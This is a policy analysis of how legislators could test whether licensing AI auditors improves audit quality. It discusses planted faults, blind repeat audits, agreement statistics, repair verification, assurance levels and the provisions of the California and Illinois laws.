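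A test can also narrow what auditors learn. BSA, a software industry group, warned California in a letter on SB 813 that designating auditors before the field had matured could favour particular methods and benchmarks. BSA has an interest in the matter, since its members might have to pay for audits, but the warning is reasonable. If one technique can find every planted fault, candidates will study that technique and neglect the others. Examiners could reduce this risk by asking outside researchers to contribute new kinds of fault every year.

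### Blind repeat audits

Planted faults show how well auditors find problems that examiners have thought of. To test auditors on real problems, a second team can do a blind repeat audit, examining the same version of the system with the same access but without seeing the first team's report. The first team should not know in advance which of its audits will be repeated.

Suppose the two teams each judge whether 20 of the chatbot's safeguards work, and they agree on 15. Some of this agreement is luck. If each team approved half of the safeguards at random, they would agree on about 10. A statistic called Cohen's kappa removes the expected luck by dividing the extra agreement by the most extra agreement possible:

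kappa = (15 − 10) / (20 − 10) = 0.5

A kappa of 0 means that the teams agreed no more often than they would by chance, and 1 means that they always agreed. Correcting for chance matters most when auditors approve nearly everything. Two teams that each approved 90 per cent of safeguards at random would agree on 16.4 out of 20 on average. If they agreed on 17, or 85 per cent, kappa would be only 0.17.

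Twenty judgements are also too few for a precise estimate. If they give a kappa of 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.9. A regulator would need around 290 judgements to estimate kappa to within 0.1, which probably means combining many audits.

Two teams can agree and both be wrong, but comparing their findings gives a rough estimate of how many faults both missed. Suppose the first team finds 12 real faults and the second finds 10, with eight faults on both lists. The second team found two thirds of the first team's faults. If it also found two thirds of all the faults, the system has 15 (10 ÷ ⅔). Together the teams found 14 different faults, so about one remains. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way. The estimate is too low if some faults are hard for every team to find, and the most dangerous faults may well be among them.

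A repeat audit can cost as much as the original. The developer also has to preserve the version that the first team examined, and it may not want a second group of outsiders seeing its secrets. According to Latham & Watkins, Illinois lets developers restrict what auditors write down and forbid them to copy or remove material, so a second team there may have little of the first team's evidence.

A government could have its own staff repeat a random sample of audits. Stein and colleagues recommend that public AI safety institutes review other auditors' work. They suggest that public bodies in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the European Union may need hundreds of employees for AI auditing, though they call their estimates rough. Repeating only a random sample would cost less than repeating every audit, and every auditor would still face the possibility of a repeat.

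### Whether developers fix what auditors find

A fault that an auditor reports can still harm people if the developer doesn't fix it. A regulator could record each serious finding, its date and the auditor's recommended remedy, then have the system retested after a set period. California's AB 1405 would supply much of this information, because it requires the auditor's report to describe, where appropriate, measures that would reasonably address each fault (CalMatters reproduces the text), but at present only the company receives that report.

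Suppose auditors report 40 serious faults and the developers say they have fixed 34. Testers pick 20 of the 34 at random and find that 16 of the fixes work. If the other fixes work at the same rate, the developers have fixed about 27 of the 40 faults, or 68 per cent, compared with 85 per cent by their own count. This retesting is worth paying for. When OpenAI reported that it had patched the flaws in its monitoring system this summer, the evaluators who had found them did not verify the patches.

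An auditor can raise her repair rate by reporting only faults that are easy to fix. Regulators should therefore read the rate alongside her results on planted faults, which would show what she tends to miss. A high repair rate counts in favour of licensing only if developers respond better to licensed auditors than to unlicensed ones.

### Licensed and unlicensed auditors on the same system

Comparing the two kinds of auditor on their ordinary work would be misleading, because careful developers may hire licensed auditors and have fewer faults to find. Giving both the same systems removes that problem. Suppose a licensed team and an unlicensed team examine a set of systems that contain 100 planted faults:

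| | Unlicensed team found it | Unlicensed team missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed team found it | 50 | 20 |
| Licensed team missed it | 10 | 20 |

The licensed team found 70 faults and the unlicensed team 60. Only the 30 faults that one team found and the other missed help to show which team is better. The licensed team found 20 of these and the unlicensed team 10. If the teams were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in ten, so the result is suggestive but could be luck. With twice as many faults and the same proportions, such a split would occur by chance less than one time in 50. A real trial would also need many teams, because one pair is weak evidence about auditors in general.

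A licence for auditors can work purely by keeping out the bad ones, so a selection effect is not necessarily a problem here. If auditors who would fail the examination miss many more faults than those who would pass, the licence could help even without teaching auditors anything. A certificate for developers, by contrast, reduces harm mainly by changing how they behave.

The trial has to include auditors whom the licence would exclude. Comparing certified auditors with those who never applied for a voluntary certificate wouldn't ensure this, because some who never applied are excellent. The best trial would take place before the licence exists. Every volunteer would take the proposed examination, and an independent office would keep the scores secret for a year while the volunteers went on auditing. The office would then use repeat audits to check whether the high scorers had found more real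 faults than the low scorers. Weak auditors have little reason to volunteer, so the office would probably have to pay people to take part.

### AI Assurance Levels

An auditor with full access to a company will usually find more than an equally skilled one who sees only a demonstration version. A fair comparison therefore has to record how much each auditor could examine. Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for this, with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that indicate how much confidence to place in an audit's conclusions.

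At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mainly reach conclusions about a particular system. AAL-1 matches current best practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. For the most advanced developers, they propose AAL-2 as a near-term goal. It requires more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet, and Brundage and colleagues call for research and early pilots to make them feasible.

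Suppose licensed auditors work at AAL-2 and find an average of 12 faults, while unlicensed auditors work at AAL-1 and find eight. The extra four may come entirely from better access. Researchers should compare auditors at the same level so that they don't attribute to the licence an effect of the access the contract allowed.

The levels also need testing, because they describe the conditions of an audit and don't measure its results. An AAL-2 audit probably misses fewer faults than an AAL-1 audit. To check, researchers could plant the same faults in two copies of a system and give equally skilled teams different access. If the team with deeper access found many more of the faults, a government might do more good by requiring AAL-2 than by licensing auditors.

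Brundage and colleagues also propose a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, the American body that inspects accountants. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke an auditor's accreditation. Accreditation would have several tiers, with endorsements for specialities, which would suit separate planted-fault tests for subjects such as medicine and cybersecurity. They also recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for independent studies of audit quality and make the results public. Companies' money should go through a common pool, since a developer that funded a study directly could favour researchers who approved of its auditor.

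### Designs for introducing a licence

A government can make its licence much easier to study by drawing lots to decide which audits go to licensed auditors and which to unlicensed ones. The two groups of developers would then be alike on average, so a later difference in missed faults or working repairs would probably be due to the auditors. Stein and colleagues suggest appointing firms from a pool according to their expertise. A regulator could keep that rule and draw lots among the firms with the right expertise. However, there are few large developers, and in a draw among ten, the careful ones could easily end up mostly in one group.

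Staggered dates work when everyone will eventually need the credential. Suppose 20 audit firms meet the criteria for designation as IVOs, and the state draws lots to designate ten this year and the other ten next year. If the share of faults missed during the first year falls from 30 to 20 per cent in the early group and from 30 to 28 per cent in the later group, designation seems to have reduced the share by eight percentage points. Because all 20 firms had qualified, this would measure whether holding the credential makes a firm more careful, perhaps because it has something to lose, but not whether the criteria pick good auditors. With only ten firms in each group, the estimate would also be imprecise.

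Comparing states doesn't require a draw, but it is the weakest of these designs because the same models are available in every state. Incident reports would also differ between states because developers have 72 hours to report a critical incident in Illinois and New York, but 15 days in California.

A sunset clause ends a scheme on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Legislators can repeal any licence, but under a sunset clause those who want to keep it have to make the case for it. A three-year trial with ten developers would provide 30 developer-years, or 15 in each group, about a third of what the government would need to detect even a halving of incidents. A renewal decision after three years should therefore depend on measures of audit quality. Auditors may also hesitate to spend time and money on a licence that could soon expire, which is a reason to keep the trial's entry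 costs low.

### What the current laws allow

California's two acts leave more room for these tests than their wording suggests. Under SB 813, the Government Operations Agency may add its own criteria for IVOs, so it could require applicants to find planted faults and, where clients agree, to accept blind repeat audits. According to the text reproduced by GovBuddy, the agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing companies, and report the groups' findings to the legislature. These groups could design the tests.

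AB 1405 lets the agency adopt further professional standards on competence, and registered auditors must follow them. The agency could probably use this power to require a yearly planted-fault test. But accountants could avoid the test by following their own profession's standards instead.

The agency has less power over audit reports because neither act clearly allows it to collect them for research. Auditors must keep their records for ten years, so researchers could study old audits if legislators gave them access.

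Illinois requires developers to publish a redacted copy of each audit report. Latham & Watkins writes that state officials also receive a redacted copy, although a California committee's analysis had described them as able to read the full reports. The redacted passages may contain the evidence a reviewer needs. A New York bill, published by the New York State Senate, would let officials inspect an unredacted report on request.

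| Design | California | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment of auditors | Possible among volunteers; no developer has to be audited | Ruled out as a general rule, because each developer hires its own auditor; possible among volunteers |
| Staggered dates | Ruled out for compulsory registration, which starts for everyone on 1 January 2029; possible for IVOs | Audits start on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later |
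| Licensed and unlicensed auditors on one system | Possible for IVOs and other registered auditors; unregistered auditors may not do covered audits from 2029 | Possible, because auditors need no credential |
| Pilot with a sunset clause | Needs a new law, because neither act expires | There is no licence to put on trial |

Illinois's later start for growing companies would be a poor substitute for a staggered rollout in measuring the effect of licensing. Companies that cross the $500 million revenue threshold in 2030 will differ from those that crossed it years earlier, and comparing the two groups would measure the effect of audits instead of licensing auditors.

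Illinois could be more useful as a source of unlicensed auditors to compare with California's IVOs, if developers agreed to repeat audits. The state requires no licence, certificate or registration for the people who do its audits, according to a column in CPA Practice Advisor, a trade publication for accountants.

An early version of SB 813 limited each designation to a renewable three-year term, according to CalMatters. The enacted law sets no term. Restoring the limit would give the agency a regular occasion to retest each IVO, which makes sense because last year's methods may not work on this year's models. The scheme itself would continue, so the limit would not be a sunset clause.

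### A model evidence file

A legislature could ask for the following evidence before it adopts a licence and again when the licence comes up for renewal. The evidence should come from an office that neither runs the scheme nor earns money from it, and outside researchers should be able to check the data.

| Question | Before adoption | At renewal after three years |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong in audits now? | Documented bad audits and the cause of each: poor skills, dishonesty or limited access | New cases, under the same definitions |
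| Does the examination identify better auditors? | A trial with secret scores that compares candidates who would pass with those who would fail | Planted-fault results for licensed auditors and a comparison group, including false alarms |
| Do auditors reach the same conclusions? | Kappa from a pilot, with its margin of error | Kappa and estimated missed faults from a random sample of real audits |
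| Do developers fix the faults? | Share of serious faults in voluntary audits with repairs that pass a second test | The same share for licensed and unlicensed auditors |
| How much could auditors examine? | Expected assurance level for each kind of audit | Actual level, so that comparisons are fair |
| Are there enough auditors? | Forecast of how many will pass, how many audits they can do and what they will charge | Actual numbers and fees |
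| Has harm changed? | Serious incidents per developer-year | Updated figures, with the smallest change that the data could have detected |
| What result would end the scheme? | A written rule, fixed before anyone sees the data | Whether the scheme met the rule |

BSA argued that policymakers should determine where independent verification is necessary before regulating those who provide it. The first row partly addresses this point because it covers what is wrong with current audits. It also helps the legislature decide whether to require better access for auditors instead of an examination.

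The rule in the last row should account for the supply of auditors as well as their quality. Suppose unlicensed auditors find 60 per cent of serious faults and can do 100 audits a year, while licensed auditors can do only 75. If the systems have similar numbers of faults, licensed auditors must find 80 per cent to match the old total (100 × 0.6 = 75 × 0.8). The legislature could make the licence lapse unless licensed auditors find more than 80 per cent and the whole margin of error is above that figure. If the margin of error includes 80 per cent, the legislature could extend the trial for a year with more planted faults and more repeat audits, and keep the sunset clause.
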